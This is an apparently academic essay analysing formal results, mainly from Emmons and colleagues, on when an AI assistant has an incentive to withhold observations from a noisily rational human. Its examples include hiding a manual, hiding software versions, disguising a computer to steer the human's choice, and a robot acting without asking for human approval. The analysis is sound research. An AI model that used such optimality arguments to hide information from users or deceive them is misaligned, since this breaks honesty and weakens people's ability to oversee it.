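In Emmons and colleagues' formal model, H reads both the manual and the summary perfectly. After reading the manual, she knows the exact state of the world, including which flag is better, and she errs only because some of the gaps are small. Their intuitive reason for preferring the summary is that the manual is more complicated and therefore "more likely to be misinterpreted". That is a sensible worry about real manuals, but it doesn't apply to their model.

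Her error rate does not depend on how much she has to read, because the calculation has no term for length, reading time or misunderstanding. She would still err 26.9% of the time if the manual were a single line stating that flag 1 is better by 1, and still only 1.8% of the time if the summary ran to a hundred pages but left out the size of the gap.

In *Attention Management*, the economists Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model a situation closer to the story about the manual. A well-intentioned principal informs a person who has to make an effort to process information. The principal cares about the quality of the person's decision but not about how much effort it takes. They show that full information is always best when there is only one issue to learn about. When there are several, the principal may withhold some information so that the person attends to the rest. But H has unlimited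 attention in the flags example, so hiding the size of the gap doesn't help H notice anything else.

So the example doesn't support the general claim that people do better with short documents. A short summary that left out *which* flag was better would be useless to her, while a long one that made a small advantage look larger would help her as much as tldr does. (It would have to do this by averaging over cases, as tldr does, since she can't be fooled about the average.)

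### From one β to every β

The example uses β = 1, but Emmons and colleagues prove in Proposition 6.3 that a similar game exists for every level of rationality β > 0. In each of these games, neither player has private information, and the assistant must withhold observations to do as well as possible for a human with that β.

Only the product of β and the gap affects her choices, so the proof rescales the rewards. If β = 0.1, the flags can be worth 70 and 10. She then errs exactly as often as in the original example, and her expected utility is ten times as large, at 39.28 with the summary and 38.62 with the manual. If β = 5, flags worth 1.4 and 0.2 also leave her error rate unchanged.

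The proposition states that for each person there is *some* game with this incentive, and the proof builds the game to suit her. It doesn't follow that the incentive is common, or that any one game has it at every β. But the rescaling does show that nobody with a finite β is so reliable that an assistant would never have a reason to withhold something from her.

The incentive in Proposition 6.3 is also harder to dismiss than some others. When H can learn from the pattern of what the assistant hides, single actions may interfere with her observations even though the policy as a whole does not. Emmons and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.7 that, with an optimal human, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. This result does not hold for a Boltzmann-rational human. In the flags example, the assistant always opens the summary, so H learns nothing from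 that choice and has less information.

### How the incentive changes with β

Now keep the flags at 7 and 1 and let β vary:

| β | Expected utility with manual | Expected utility with summary | Gain from withholding the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.263 | 2.924 | −0.339 |
| 0.5 | 3.709 | 3.523 | −0.185 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 | +0.066 |
| 1.3 | 3.893 | 3.978 | +0.086 |
| 2 | 3.940 | 3.999 | +0.058 |
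| 3 | 3.976 | 4.000 | +0.024 |

The two pages are equally good when β is about 0.77. Below that, the assistant should open the manual. The gain from withholding it is largest near β = 1.3, at about 2% of what she could get, and shrinks at higher β because she makes few mistakes with either page.

If the assistant withholds the manual from someone whose β is 0.25, she loses 0.339, about four times the largest possible gain. An assistant that thought her β was either 0.25 or 1.3 would have to be about 80% sure of the higher figure before it opened the summary. So the assistant in this example has a reason to withhold the manual only if it can estimate her reliability fairly well, and real estimates of β are seldom that good. I expect this to be the more important limit in practice.

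Counting H's mistakes would mislead the assistant here. H errs less often with the summary at every β, because σ flattens out as the gap grows, so a small gap adds more errors than an equally likely large gap removes. At β = 0.5 she picks the wrong flag 12% of the time with the summary and 20% with the manual, but she does better with the manual because her mistakes are concentrated in cases where the wrong flag is only slightly worse. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) makes the same point in general: less random choices do not always bring a higher expected payoff. An assistant trained to minimise errors would withhold the manual from everyone, including the people who need it most.

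### When news about a gap does harm

The flags example is one case of a general condition for choices between two options. Measured from the worse option, a choice with a gap of Δ is worth

f(Δ) = Δ × σ(βΔ).

Suppose that H already knows which option is better, and the assistant can give her news about the size of the gap between them. If her beliefs are calibrated, the gaps she might see after the news average out to the gap she saw before it. On average, she therefore gains from the news where f is convex (curving upwards), because the average of f over the possible gaps is higher than f at the average gap, and she loses where f is concave.

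Write z for βΔ. Differentiating twice gives

f″(Δ) = β × σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)) × [2 − z × (2σ(z) − 1)].

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so the sign changes where z × (2σ(z) − 1) = 2, which is at z of about 2.4. She is then right σ(2.4) = 92% of the time. Learning the size of an advantage therefore tends to help her if she is less accurate than that and to hurt her if she is more accurate. She chooses more carefully when she learns that the gap is larger, and less carefully when she learns that it is smaller. If she is already right 98% of the time, her accuracy can rise by at most two percentage points but can fall by much more.

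The 92% rule is exact only for small pieces of news. For an average gap of 4, it gives a threshold of β = 0.6, which is where the assistant would start withholding if the better flag were worth either 4.1 or 3.9. If the possible values are 7 and 1, the threshold rises to 0.77 because the smaller gap lies well inside the convex region. The threshold could fall again if the assistant could open a page that gave the figures in only some of the cases where the better flag was worth 1, and otherwise just named the better flag. With that page, the assistant could improve slightly on the manual from a β of about 0.62.

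News of a very small gap can be harmless. Suppose the flags are equally good half the time and one is better by 8 the other half, with β still at 1. The average gap is still 4, so the summary is still worth 3.928 (when the flags tie, it names one of them at random). The manual is now worth 3.999, because she loses nothing by choosing either flag when they are equally good. Her expected loss is largest when she learns of a gap near 1.28/β, as with a rival option on a menu. This explains why the incentive in the original example peaks near β = 1.3, where 1.28/β is close to the smaller gap of 1.

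The case for withholding also weakens quickly if the news might change which option is better. Suppose flag 2 is worth 0, and flag 1 is equally likely to be worth 9 or −1. Before she reads anything, flag 1 looks better by 4, and at β = 1 she gets 3.928. If she learns its true value first, she gets

0.5 × 9 × σ(9) − 0.5 × 1 × σ(−1) = 4.365.

The news is worth 0.44 to her, close to the 0.5 it would be worth to a perfect chooser. She still sometimes picks flag 1 after learning it is worse, but much less often than before.

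### Very small and very large β

Emmons and colleagues prove two results about the extremes of β, both for a single choice among any number of options. Proposition E.1 concerns people who choose almost at random. It states that for any signal, there is a range of β just above 0 in which H does at least as well with the signal as without it.

At β = 0 she chooses at random, so the signal makes no difference. As β rises from 0, her expected utility initially grows at a rate equal to the variance of the options' utilities as she sees them. With two options, that variance is Δ²/4, where Δ is the gap between their utilities. The summary gives her a gap of 4 and a rate of 16/4 = 4. The manual gives her a gap of 7 or 1 and an average rate of (49/4 + 1/4)/2 = 6.25. The manual's rate is higher because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. At β = 0.1, these rates give estimated expected utilities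 of 2.40 for the summary and 2.63 for the manual, close to the exact values of 2.39 and 2.60. The same argument works for any signal, since the variance of averages can't exceed the average of variances.

Proposition E.2 covers people who almost always choose correctly. It adds the condition that the same option is best whatever the signal reveals, because a sufficiently accurate chooser would want to know if another option was better. If the signal also changes at least one of the gaps, the assistant prefers to withhold it once β is large enough.

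The inequality in the printed statement of E.2 is reversed. The statement repeats the wording of E.1, that expected utility without the signal is at most expected utility with it. "At most" should read "at least", because the proof is meant to show that the gain from obtaining the signal is negative, and the surrounding text also describes a preference for interference.

At large β, the expected loss from a gap of Δ is roughly Δ × exp(−βΔ), so the smallest gap accounts for nearly all of H's losses. A signal that changes the gap must sometimes make it smaller than its average. At β = 3, H loses 0.024 with the manual, almost all of it when the gap is 1, and 0.00002 with the summary. The loss with the manual is nearly a thousand times larger, but both losses are small. E.2 concerns the direction of the incentive, and a slight penalty for hiding information, or a slight benefit from having it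 later, would be enough to reverse the assistant's decision.

A related pattern appears when the party with the information has its own aims. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that wants a user to accept an offer, such as a trip or a product. If she chooses perfectly, the platform should put the same badge on all the good offers and just enough bad ones to leave her barely willing to accept. A Boltzmann-rational user who is barely willing accepts only half the time, so the platform has to make the badge more selective. The less rational she is, the more it should reveal. She also does at least as well as she would under the policy designed for perfect choosers. The paper also gives a case in which a Boltzmann-rational user is better off with the less informative of two signals, so this effect doesn't depend on the structure of assistance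 games.

### Why removing options is different

Removing an option helps most when β is small. If H has the manual and the assistant removes the worse flag, she always gets 4, a gain of 2 at β = 0, 0.74 at β = 0.25, 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 3. Withholding the manual gains nothing at β = 0, does harm between β = 0 and β = 0.77, and helps above that. By β = 2 it gains 0.058, almost as much as the 0.060 from removing the worse flag, because she makes hardly any mistakes with the summary.

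Making the gap between options look a little larger does little to help a person who chooses nearly at random, but removing the bad options does help her. This also resolves an apparent conflict within Emmons and colleagues' paper. In its product-choice simulation, the incentive to interfere is strongest at the lowest β because hiding a product makes it impossible to choose.

Removing a flag also requires the assistant to know which one is worse for H, whereas preferring the summary only requires it to know how reliable she is and how much is usually at stake. Suppose that one flag makes the command faster, the other makes it more thorough, and only H knows which she cares about. The right flag is worth 7 or 1 to her, with equal probability, and the wrong one is worth 0. The summary identifies the faster flag, and the manual adds how much difference the choice makes. If an assistant with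 no idea what she wants removed a flag, she would get 2 on average. But at β = 1, the same assistant would still calculate that the summary is worth 3.928 to her and the manual 3.862.

An assistant's uncertainty about the human's preferences therefore protects her less against withheld observations than against removed options. An assistant that is unsure which option she prefers has a reason to let her choose, but it may still have a reason to control what she knows when she chooses.

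### Why a communication channel doesn't help

Letting the assistant talk to H does remove another incentive to withhold observations that Emmons and colleagues identify. In their example, H wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. There are ten versions. She sees a list of the available ones, but only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software. Installing an available and compatible version is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. The assistant can't speak to her, but it can hide versions from the list.

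The assistant's best policy is to hide every incompatible version, so that H can install any version she sees and get a utility of 1. If four versions were available and only two were compatible, the full list would leave her guessing, with an expected utility of 0.5. By hiding the incompatible versions, the assistant conveys which ones are compatible, which is more useful to H than the full list. It has this reason to hide information even though H makes no mistakes.

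The assistant no longer has this reason to hide things if it has a free and unlimited channel to H. Theorem 4.5 establishes that some optimal pair of policies then involves no observation-interfering actions. The proof starts from an optimal pair that may involve interference and changes it so that the assistant shows H the full list and sends her everything it has observed. H knows the assistant's original policy, which is deterministic, so she can work out which versions it would have hidden and act as though it had hidden them.

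At least in principle, telling a person the truth can achieve everything that hiding part of it would. But Emmons and colleagues expect interference with observations to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text messages, because real communication takes time and effort, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

A channel from H to the assistant can remove the third incentive in a similar way. In another example, H picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later has to pick one for her. She cares strongly about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and weakly about the brand. If both computers on offer are ordinary, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine, so that her choice reveals the stronger preference instead.

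A good first choice is worth 1 and a good later choice is worth 10. If each preference is equally likely, the trick lowers her payoff by 0.5 on average the first time and raises it by 5 later. It also gives her a false picture of what she is choosing between, unless she knows that the assistant does this. If she can tell the assistant what she prefers, it doesn't need the trick. Emmons and colleagues prove that when there are communication channels in both directions, there is an optimal pair of policies in which she takes what she sees at face value and the assistant doesn't interfere.

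Neither channel solves the problem with the flags, because the assistant has no private information to send and doesn't need to learn anything from her. If it opens the manual and adds a message recommending flag 1, she already knows that flag 1 is better, so the message leaves both expected utilities unchanged and she errs as often as before. If it sends the recommendation instead of opening the manual, the recommendation is just its own version of the summary.

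The proofs of Theorems 4.2 and 4.5 work only if the human can act as though she had seen less. Once H knows that only 1 is at stake, she can't choose as carefully as she would if 4 were at stake. Garber and colleagues found that extra communication or information never lowers the shared payoff in their off-switch games when both players act optimally. In the flags game, it can lower the payoff, because a message can add to what H knows but can't take anything away.

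## Whether the noise is mistake, taste or effort

The calculations so far score a person by the expected utility of the option she picks, so she loses whenever she doesn't pick the best one. But the Boltzmann formula can also describe people who aren't making mistakes. McFadden derived it by assuming that people always take what they want most at the time. More recent work derives it by assuming that people could choose more accurately, but only by thinking harder than the choice is worth.

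Suppose someone orders tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% of the time, which fits the formula with β = 1 and a gap of 1. She might always want tea but sometimes press the wrong button. She might want coffee on 27% of days. Or she might have to think about which drink she would enjoy more, and often not bother. Her orders look the same in all three cases, but an assistant that takes coffee off the menu raises her welfare by 0.27 if she presses wrong buttons, raises it by 0.38 if she is saving effort, and lowers it by 0.31 if her tastes vary.

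### Three measures of welfare

If the noise is mistake, her welfare is V, the expected utility of what she picks.

If the noise is taste, an option's utility on a particular day is U(a) + ε(a), where U(a) is its average and ε(a) is how much more or less than usual she wants it. She knows ε(a), though the observer doesn't, so she always gets the best option of the day. If ε follows the Gumbel distribution from McFadden's model, centred on zero, that option is worth on average

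L = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × U(a)).

Economists call L the log-sum. *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models* (Rosen and Small, 1981) adapted the usual tools for measuring consumers' welfare to discrete choices, and the log-sum is now the standard welfare measure for logit models.

For options worth 2, 1 and 0 on average at β = 1, the log-sum is log(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 2.408. This is more than the best option's average of 2 because on some days she wants another option more. Under the Gumbel distribution, the option she picks is worth 2.408 to her on average, no matter which one it is, so she is on average no worse off on the 9% of days when she picks the option with an average utility of 0.

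If the noise is effort, she gives up some accuracy to save herself thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with someone who would choose with probabilities p0(a) if she did no thinking at all. Thinking lets her shift probability towards better options, at a cost. They assume that this cost depends only on the probabilities, that it costs more to bring about something less likely, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so she maximises

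Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / p0(a)).

A high β now means that thinking is cheap. The maximum is at p(a) = p0(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that log(p(a) / p0(a)) = β × U(a) − log Z. Putting this into the expression above cancels the utilities and leaves (1/β) × log Z. If she starts out equally likely to pick any of N options, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula and her welfare, net of effort, is

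L − (1/β) × log N.

Some researchers who infer goals from behaviour use this account. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite it as a theoretical justification for treating people as Boltzmann-rational.

The measures differ only in how they count the spread of her choices. The log-sum equals V plus (1/β) times the entropy of her choice probabilities. In the example with three options, the entropy is 0.832, while picking at random would give log 3 = 1.099. If the noise is taste, her welfare is 0.832 above V. If it is effort, her welfare is 1.099 − 0.832 = 0.266 below V, which is the effort she spent to choose better than at random.

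The same measures apply to the two help pages, where the better flag is worth 7 or 1 and the worse one 0. With β = 1 throughout:

| What she has | Mistake | Taste | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options worth 2, 1 and 0 | 1.575 | 2.408 | 1.309 |
| The best option alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Manual | 3.862 | 4.157 | 3.464 |
| Summary | 3.928 | 4.018 | 3.325 |

An assistant has a reason to remove options if the noise comes from mistakes or effort, but it has a reason to withhold the manual only if the noise comes from mistakes.

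### Adding and removing options

The log-sum rises with every added option. Let S be the sum of the weights exp(β × U) on the current menu. Adding option x increases the sum to S + exp(β × U(x)), and the logarithm of a larger number is larger. The gain is

−(1/β) × log(1 − p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that she picks x from the longer menu. The option worth 0 on average, which she picks 9% of the time, adds 0.094.

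This holds for very bad options too, because the formula always gives her some chance of wanting them. That is hard to accept in general, because it would mean that a person at a command line occasionally really wants to delete all her files, and that an assistant that blocks the command deprives her of something, though not much.

The mistake and taste interpretations differ most when her choices look most random. At β = 0.1, the menu of 2, 1 and 0 is worth 1.07 if the noise is mistake, 1.03 if it is effort and 12.02 if it is taste. Leaving only the best option then raises her welfare by a little under 1 if the noise is mistake or effort, but lowers it by 10 if it is taste. If the noise is mistake, removing options also helps most when β is low. So an assistant that mistakes varied tastes for error has the strongest incentive to remove options from the people this harms most.

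Effort supports removing options less strongly than the table suggests. A new option helps someone who is saving effort if it is worth more than the menu's current value to her, net of effort. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, express the same condition in terms of behaviour: she gains from the option if she would pick it more often than she would by choosing uniformly at random. For someone who makes mistakes, a new option has to be worth more than V, which is a higher bar. Take a menu with options worth 2 and 0 and add one worth 1.5. If the noise is mistake, her welfare falls from 1.762 to 1.670. If it is effort, it rises from 1.434 to 1.456, because two of the three options are now good and she needn't think so hard to avoid the bad one. (An assistant that knew all the utilities would still end up with a menu of one in both cases. It would just remove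 the worst option first.)

A more careful model of effort weakens the case further. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), study someone who doesn't know what her options are worth and decides what to find out before choosing. The effort she spends is proportional to how much she reduces her uncertainty, roughly as if each yes-or-no question took a fixed amount of effort. Her best strategy gives choice probabilities of the same form as Ortega and Braun's, but p0 now reflects what she already knows. If she can't tell the options apart before she starts, p0 is uniform and the Boltzmann formula holds exactly.

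If she already knows that one option is worse than another, whatever else she might learn, she chooses it with probability zero and puts no effort into considering it. She also ignores duplicates, so Debreu's objection about the second bicycle doesn't apply to her. An assistant gains nothing by removing such options. It can raise her welfare from 1.309 to 2 only if the three options look alike to her and it already knows which is which, because it then saves her the effort of finding out. If it removed one at random, her average welfare would fall to 1.225.

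### Why more information doesn't lower the log-sum

The log-sum is convex in the expected utilities, meaning that its value at an average of several sets of utilities is never more than the average of its values at those sets. To prove this, fix her tastes for the day, so that each ε(a) is a known number. Suppose a signal will show her one of two sets of utilities with equal probability, and that without it she sees their average. Let a be the option she would pick without the signal. With the signal, she could still pick a in both cases and do equally well on average, so picking the best option in each case is at least as good. This is true whatever her tastes are, so it is also true on average over days. The same argument works for any number of signals and any probabilities.

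With two options whose values differ by Δ, the log-sum measured from the worse option is (1/β) × log(1 + exp(β × Δ)). Its slope is σ(βΔ), and its second derivative, β × σ(βΔ) × (1 − σ(βΔ)), is always positive. The earlier result differs because the second derivative of V multiplies this same factor by a bracket that turns negative once she is right more than about 92% of the time. The case for withholding the manual depends entirely on that change of sign.

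If the noise is effort, the proof still applies, because a signal doesn't change the number of options, so the term (1/β) × log N stays the same. The result covers one person making one decision. It doesn't remove the assistant's other reasons to interfere, which arise even when the person chooses perfectly. For example, the assistant might hide incompatible versions of CUDA to tell her which ones work.

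The flags example shows particularly clearly why effort and mistake lead to different advice. The summary does improve her choices, from an expected utility of 3.862 to 3.928, whatever the source of the noise. But if the noise is effort, she pays for the improvement:

| Page | At stake | Accuracy | Cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7 | 99.9% | 0.686 |
| Manual | 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 |
| Summary | 7 or 1 | 98.2% | 0.603 |

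With the manual, she thinks hard when 7 is at stake and hardly at all when only 1 is. The summary doesn't let her tell these cases apart, so she puts in 0.603 of effort every time. Compared with the manual, the summary raises her average effort by 0.205 and improves her choices by only 0.066. The 27% error rate that made the manual look harmful is then a sensible way to save effort, and an assistant that "corrects" it makes her work for something she had decided wasn't worth the trouble.

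A real person's choices probably reflect both taste and effort. Fudenberg and Strzalecki allow for this with a parameter κ, which they call choice aversion. At β = 1, a menu is worth L − κ × log N. The noise is all taste at κ = 0, all effort at κ = 1, and a mixture in between. For the menu of 2, 1 and 0, an assistant should leave all three options if κ is below 0.23, the best two if κ is between 0.23 and 0.45, and only the best if κ is higher. It has no reason to withhold the manual at any value of κ.

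When the noise is mistake, improving every option on a menu can also lower V, as Ke (2018) shows in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*. At β = 1, a menu with options worth 2 and −5 has an expected utility of 1.994, because she almost never picks the bad one. If the options are instead worth 2.1 and 1, her expected utility falls to 1.825, because she picks the lesser option a quarter of the time. An assistant that could not remove an option might therefore calculate that it should make that option worse. The log-sum always rises when any option improves, so making an option worse never helps if the noise is taste or effort.

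This depends on how much control she has over her attention. Matějka and McKay contrast their model with an earlier one by Weibull, Mattsson and Voorneveld, in which a person can put effort into getting more precise signals about her options but can't choose what the signals are about. Her choices follow the Boltzmann formula in that model too, but better payoffs can leave her worse off. Effortful thinking protects her from the assistant's reasoning only if she can direct it to where it is useful.

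### Mistakes about the options and mistakes about oneself

Even if the noise comes from mistakes, the best menu depends on what the person is mistaken about. *Optimal menu when agents make mistakes* (Mikhalishchev, 2023) compares people who misjudge the options with people who misjudge their own tastes. For example, someone buying a used minivan may know exactly what she wants but be unable to tell a good car from a bad one. Someone buying her first new car may have accurate information about every model but not know which kind she would enjoy.

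In his simplest case, two people have tastes at −1 and +1 on a line. Each loses the square of the distance between her taste and the option she gets. A planner offers up to two options, knowing both tastes but not which person has which. The noise is uniform between −b and b. If b is at most 1, nobody makes a mistake and the planner offers −1 and +1.

Suppose b is 1.5. If people misjudge the options, the planner should move them apart, to −1.25 and +1.25, because options that differ more are harder to confuse. If people misjudge their own tastes, the planner should instead move the options closer together, to −0.67 and +0.67, which reduces the harm from each mistake. Moving the options apart wouldn't make these mistakes rarer, because a person errs when she places her own taste on the wrong side of the midpoint, and that midpoint stays the same.

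When the noise b is large enough, the planner offers only one option, at 0, to people who misjudge the options. Mikhalishchev puts this threshold at b = 4, but his formula counts a mistake only when people perceive the two options in reverse order. In his model, each person picks whichever option looks nearest to her taste. Under that rule people err more often, and a single option becomes best once b passes 2. His broader conclusion still holds. The planner should offer two different options to people who misjudge their own tastes, for any finite b.

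Mikhalishchev's simulations with seven different tastes give the same pattern. When people misjudge the options, their choices follow the Boltzmann formula, and the best menu shrinks as the noise grows. When they misjudge their tastes, the planner always offers seven distinct options and moves them closer together. Both models assume that everyone is equally error-prone and makes independent mistakes. Mikhalishchev notes that if people misjudge their tastes because they have forgotten past experiences, a shorter menu might reduce their future mistakes when they face the same choice repeatedly.

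An assistant therefore needs more than evidence of error to justify shortening the menu. A person who keeps ordering dishes she doesn't enjoy may be misreading the descriptions or may not yet know what she likes. Mikhalishchev's results support removing dishes only if she is misreading the descriptions.

### What choices can reveal

Ke points out that when someone chooses once from a fixed menu, her choice can't show whether the noise is mistake or taste, because she picks the same option either way. Tan and colleagues cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who show that even favoring simpler explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as the idea that people are trying to get what they want least.

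Ordinary choices can show signs of effort if her prior knowledge varies. Matějka and McKay show that when learning about options takes effort, adding one can make a person *more* likely to pick an option that was already there. The new option may give her a reason to investigate, and what she learns may favour an old one. No model of varying tastes can produce this effect. But if the options always look alike to her beforehand, her choices follow the plain Boltzmann formula and show no sign of effort.

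Choices between menus are more informative, because they depend on how she values her own later choices. Ke builds a test of this kind into his model. Suppose she picks from the menu of 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and can choose between that menu and a lottery that gives her each option with the same probabilities. If the noise is mistake, and she knows how often she errs, she should be indifferent, because her errors make the menu equivalent to the lottery. If it is taste, she should prefer the menu, because she would get each option on the days she wants it. If it is effort, she should prefer the lottery, which gives equally good results without any thinking. If she chooses between the two with the same β of 1, she picks the menu 50% of the time if the noise is mistake, 70% if it is taste and 43% if it is effort. Because 50% and 43% are close, separating mistake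 from effort would take several hundred choices.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki propose a simpler comparison between one option alone and a menu that contains it and another she likes equally. She is indifferent if κ = 1 and prefers the pair if κ = 0. A preference for the pair can identify varying tastes, but indifference is also what we would see from someone who makes mistakes. When she prefers to choose is also evidence. In their model, an impatient person with κ = 0 wants to decide early, and one with κ = 1 wants to put decisions off.

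Someone who can either subscribe to a magazine or decide about each issue as it comes out is choosing between menus. Leaving price aside, Fudenberg and Strzalecki calculate that a person who would skip a fraction π of the issues is more likely than not to subscribe if κ exceeds −log(1 − π) / log 2. For someone who would skip three issues in ten, the threshold is 0.51. If she prefers to buy each issue separately, that suggests she skips some mostly as a matter of taste.

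These tests have weaknesses. People may like a long menu because they enjoy imagining the possibilities, as Fudenberg and Strzalecki say of holiday plans, or dislike one because they expect regrets. The two knew of no data in 2015 on how common different attitudes to menu size and timing were. The tests also assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly. Someone who makes mistakes but expects to choose perfectly will see no advantage in a shorter menu, and may ask for a longer one in case her preferences change. An assistant can't conclude from her choice of menu that she doesn't need help.

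Until it has better evidence, an assistant has to weigh the possibilities. In the flags example, withholding the manual gains 0.066 if the noise is mistake and loses 0.139 if it is taste or effort. If a unit of utility counts equally in each case, the assistant should withhold the manual only if it is more than 68% sure that the noise is mistake. Reducing the menu of 2, 1 and 0 to its best option gains 0.425 if the noise is mistake and loses 0.408 if it is taste, so an assistant that considers only these two possibilities needs to be about 49% sure of mistake. At β = 0.1, it needs to be 91% sure. Watching her choose repeatedly from the same menu will improve its estimate of β but won't make it any surer that the noise is mistake.

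## How the incentive changes under other models of error

Even if the assistant is right to treat the noise as mistakes, it still needs to know when the person makes them. The Boltzmann formula is only one model of this, and Emmons and colleagues leave other models of the human to future work. The table below shows the results for the two help pages and the menu of 2, 1 and 0 under four patterns of error. In all four, when the person chooses between options worth 1 and 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time, as she does under the Boltzmann formula at β = 1.

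| Error pattern | Manual | Summary | Menu 2, 1, 0 | Menu 2, 1 | Menu 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 3.862 | 3.928 | 1.575 | 1.731 | 1.762 |
| Constant error | 2.924 | 2.924 | 1.462 | 1.731 | 1.462 |
| Relative to the range on the menu | 2.924 | 2.924 | 1.320 | 1.731 | 1.462 |
| Normally distributed noise | 3.866 | 3.973 | 1.622 | 1.731 | 1.782 |

Offering only the best option is worth 2 in every row, so an assistant that knows the utilities always has a reason to remove the others. It has a reason to withhold the manual in only two of the four rows.

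### Constant error

Some people may choose well when they are paying attention and at random when they aren't. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, which they revised in January 2026, model someone who maximises utility with probability α and otherwise chooses without regard to it. They note that the same formula fits a population in which a fraction α always choose well and the rest never think about it. If her lapses are equally likely to land on any option, her expected utility is

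α × (value of the best option) + (1 − α) × (plain average of the menu).

With two options, an accuracy of 73% means that α is 0.46. She picks the wrong flag 27% of the time whether the flags differ in value by 1 or by 7, so both pages give her 0.731 × 4 = 2.924. Information can never lower this person's expected utility, because it can raise but not lower the average value of the option that looks best to her, and it doesn't change the average value of the menu. In the earlier example where flag 1 is worth either 9 or −1 and flag 2 is worth 0, learning flag 1's true value raises her expected utility from 2.924 to 3.155.

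Under constant error, the assistant still gains by removing bad options, because the human may pick any of them by mistake. But it should no longer remove the middle option first. The human picks the two worse options equally often, so removing the worst gains 0.269 and removing the middle one gains nothing.

With constant error, higher stakes also no longer raise the confidence the assistant needs before taking over her decision. If she is right 73% of the time whatever the gap, an assistant that is 75% sure should take over every decision. Under the Boltzmann formula, it had to be more than 95% sure to take over a decision with a gap of 3.

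The off switch changes in the same way. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its action is worth 1, but otherwise it would be worth −50. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 would practically never approve the disaster, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.66. If she errs 27% of the time regardless, waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.731 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.269 × (−50) = −0.69,

and the robot should switch itself off without asking her.

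### Error relative to the range of values

Perhaps a gap of 1 seems large when no other gap on the menu is larger, and small next to a gap of 100. We can model this by replacing β × gap in the Boltzmann formula with k × gap / range, where the range is the difference between the best and worst options on the menu. With two options, the gap equals the range, so her accuracy is σ(k) whatever the flags are worth, and the pages are equally good again.

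This pattern gives the assistant a stronger incentive to remove the worst option. Removing the option worth 0 reduces the range from 2 to 1, which makes the gap between the other two options look twice as large to the human. The assistant gains 0.411 from the removal, compared with 0.156 under the Boltzmann formula.

However, adding a third flag can reverse the result for the two pages. Suppose she knows that this flag is worth −7, and k = 10. She almost never picks it, but it widens the range, so the size of the gap between the other two flags now affects her choice. Her expected utility is 3.897 with the summary and 3.865 with the manual, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

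The result also depends on whether she measures the range on the current menu or over all her recent decisions. Someone who always reads the manual gets used to values between 0 and 7, while someone who always reads the summary gets used to values between 0 and 4. If people adapt this way, a gap of 1 will look small to the manual reader, and the summary is better at every k above 0. At k = 1, the summary gives her 2.924 and the manual 2.827.

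### Normally distributed noise

Normally distributed errors are at least as natural as the Gumbel-distributed ones behind the Boltzmann formula. If the difference between her errors about the two options has standard deviation s, she picks the better one with probability Φ(Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice with a gap of Δ is then worth

f(Δ) = Δ × Φ(Δ/s).

Write z for Δ/s and φ for the normal density. Differentiating twice gives

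f″(Δ) = φ(z) × (2 − z²) / s,

which turns negative when z passes √2, or about 1.41. She is then right 92% of the time, the same figure as under the Boltzmann formula to the nearest percentage point. The gain from withholding the manual is 0.107, larger than the Boltzmann figure of 0.066, because normal noise makes errors vanish faster as the gap grows. At a gap of 4 she errs only 0.7% of the time.

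The incentive doesn't depend on the exponential form. It comes from graded error, though not every kind produces it. The human's expected loss from a choice is the gap in value between the options times her error rate. If the error rate falls fast enough as the gap grows, this loss rises from zero, peaks and then falls back towards zero. The curve must level out as it falls, which makes it convex there, so information that makes the gap more variable within that region raises her average loss.

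If her error rate falls slowly enough, her expected loss never falls as the gap grows. Suppose she errs with probability 1 / (2 + gap), which is a third of the time at a gap of 1, a sixth at 4 and a ninth at 7. With the summary, she loses 4/6 = 0.667 on average. With the manual, she loses 7/9 half the time and 1/3 the other half, for an average of 0.556. The assistant should therefore still open the manual, even though her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

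If a Boltzmann-rational person also occasionally lapses and picks at random, the gain from the summary shrinks in proportion to how often she lapses, but doesn't change sign.

### Length and complexity

The intuitive story about the manual was that people misread long documents. To model this directly, suppose she picks the wrong flag 10% of the time after reading the manual and 2% of the time after reading the summary, whatever is at stake. The manual is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the summary 0.98 × 4 = 3.92. The summary is worth more because she misreads it less often, and it would still be worth more if the two possible gaps were equal and the manual's extra figures gave her no information.

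If the manual could change her decision, the assistant has to weigh that benefit against the chance that she misreads it. In the earlier example of the flag worth 9 or −1, the manual is worth 4.5 − 5e to her if she errs at rate e when using it. A summary that only names the flag that is better on average is still worth 3.92, so the manual is better as long as e is below about 12%.

Another remedy under this model is for the assistant to write a single line that names the better flag and gives both values. That line would be as short as the summary and omit nothing relevant to the choice. Under the Boltzmann formula, it would be no better than the full manual.

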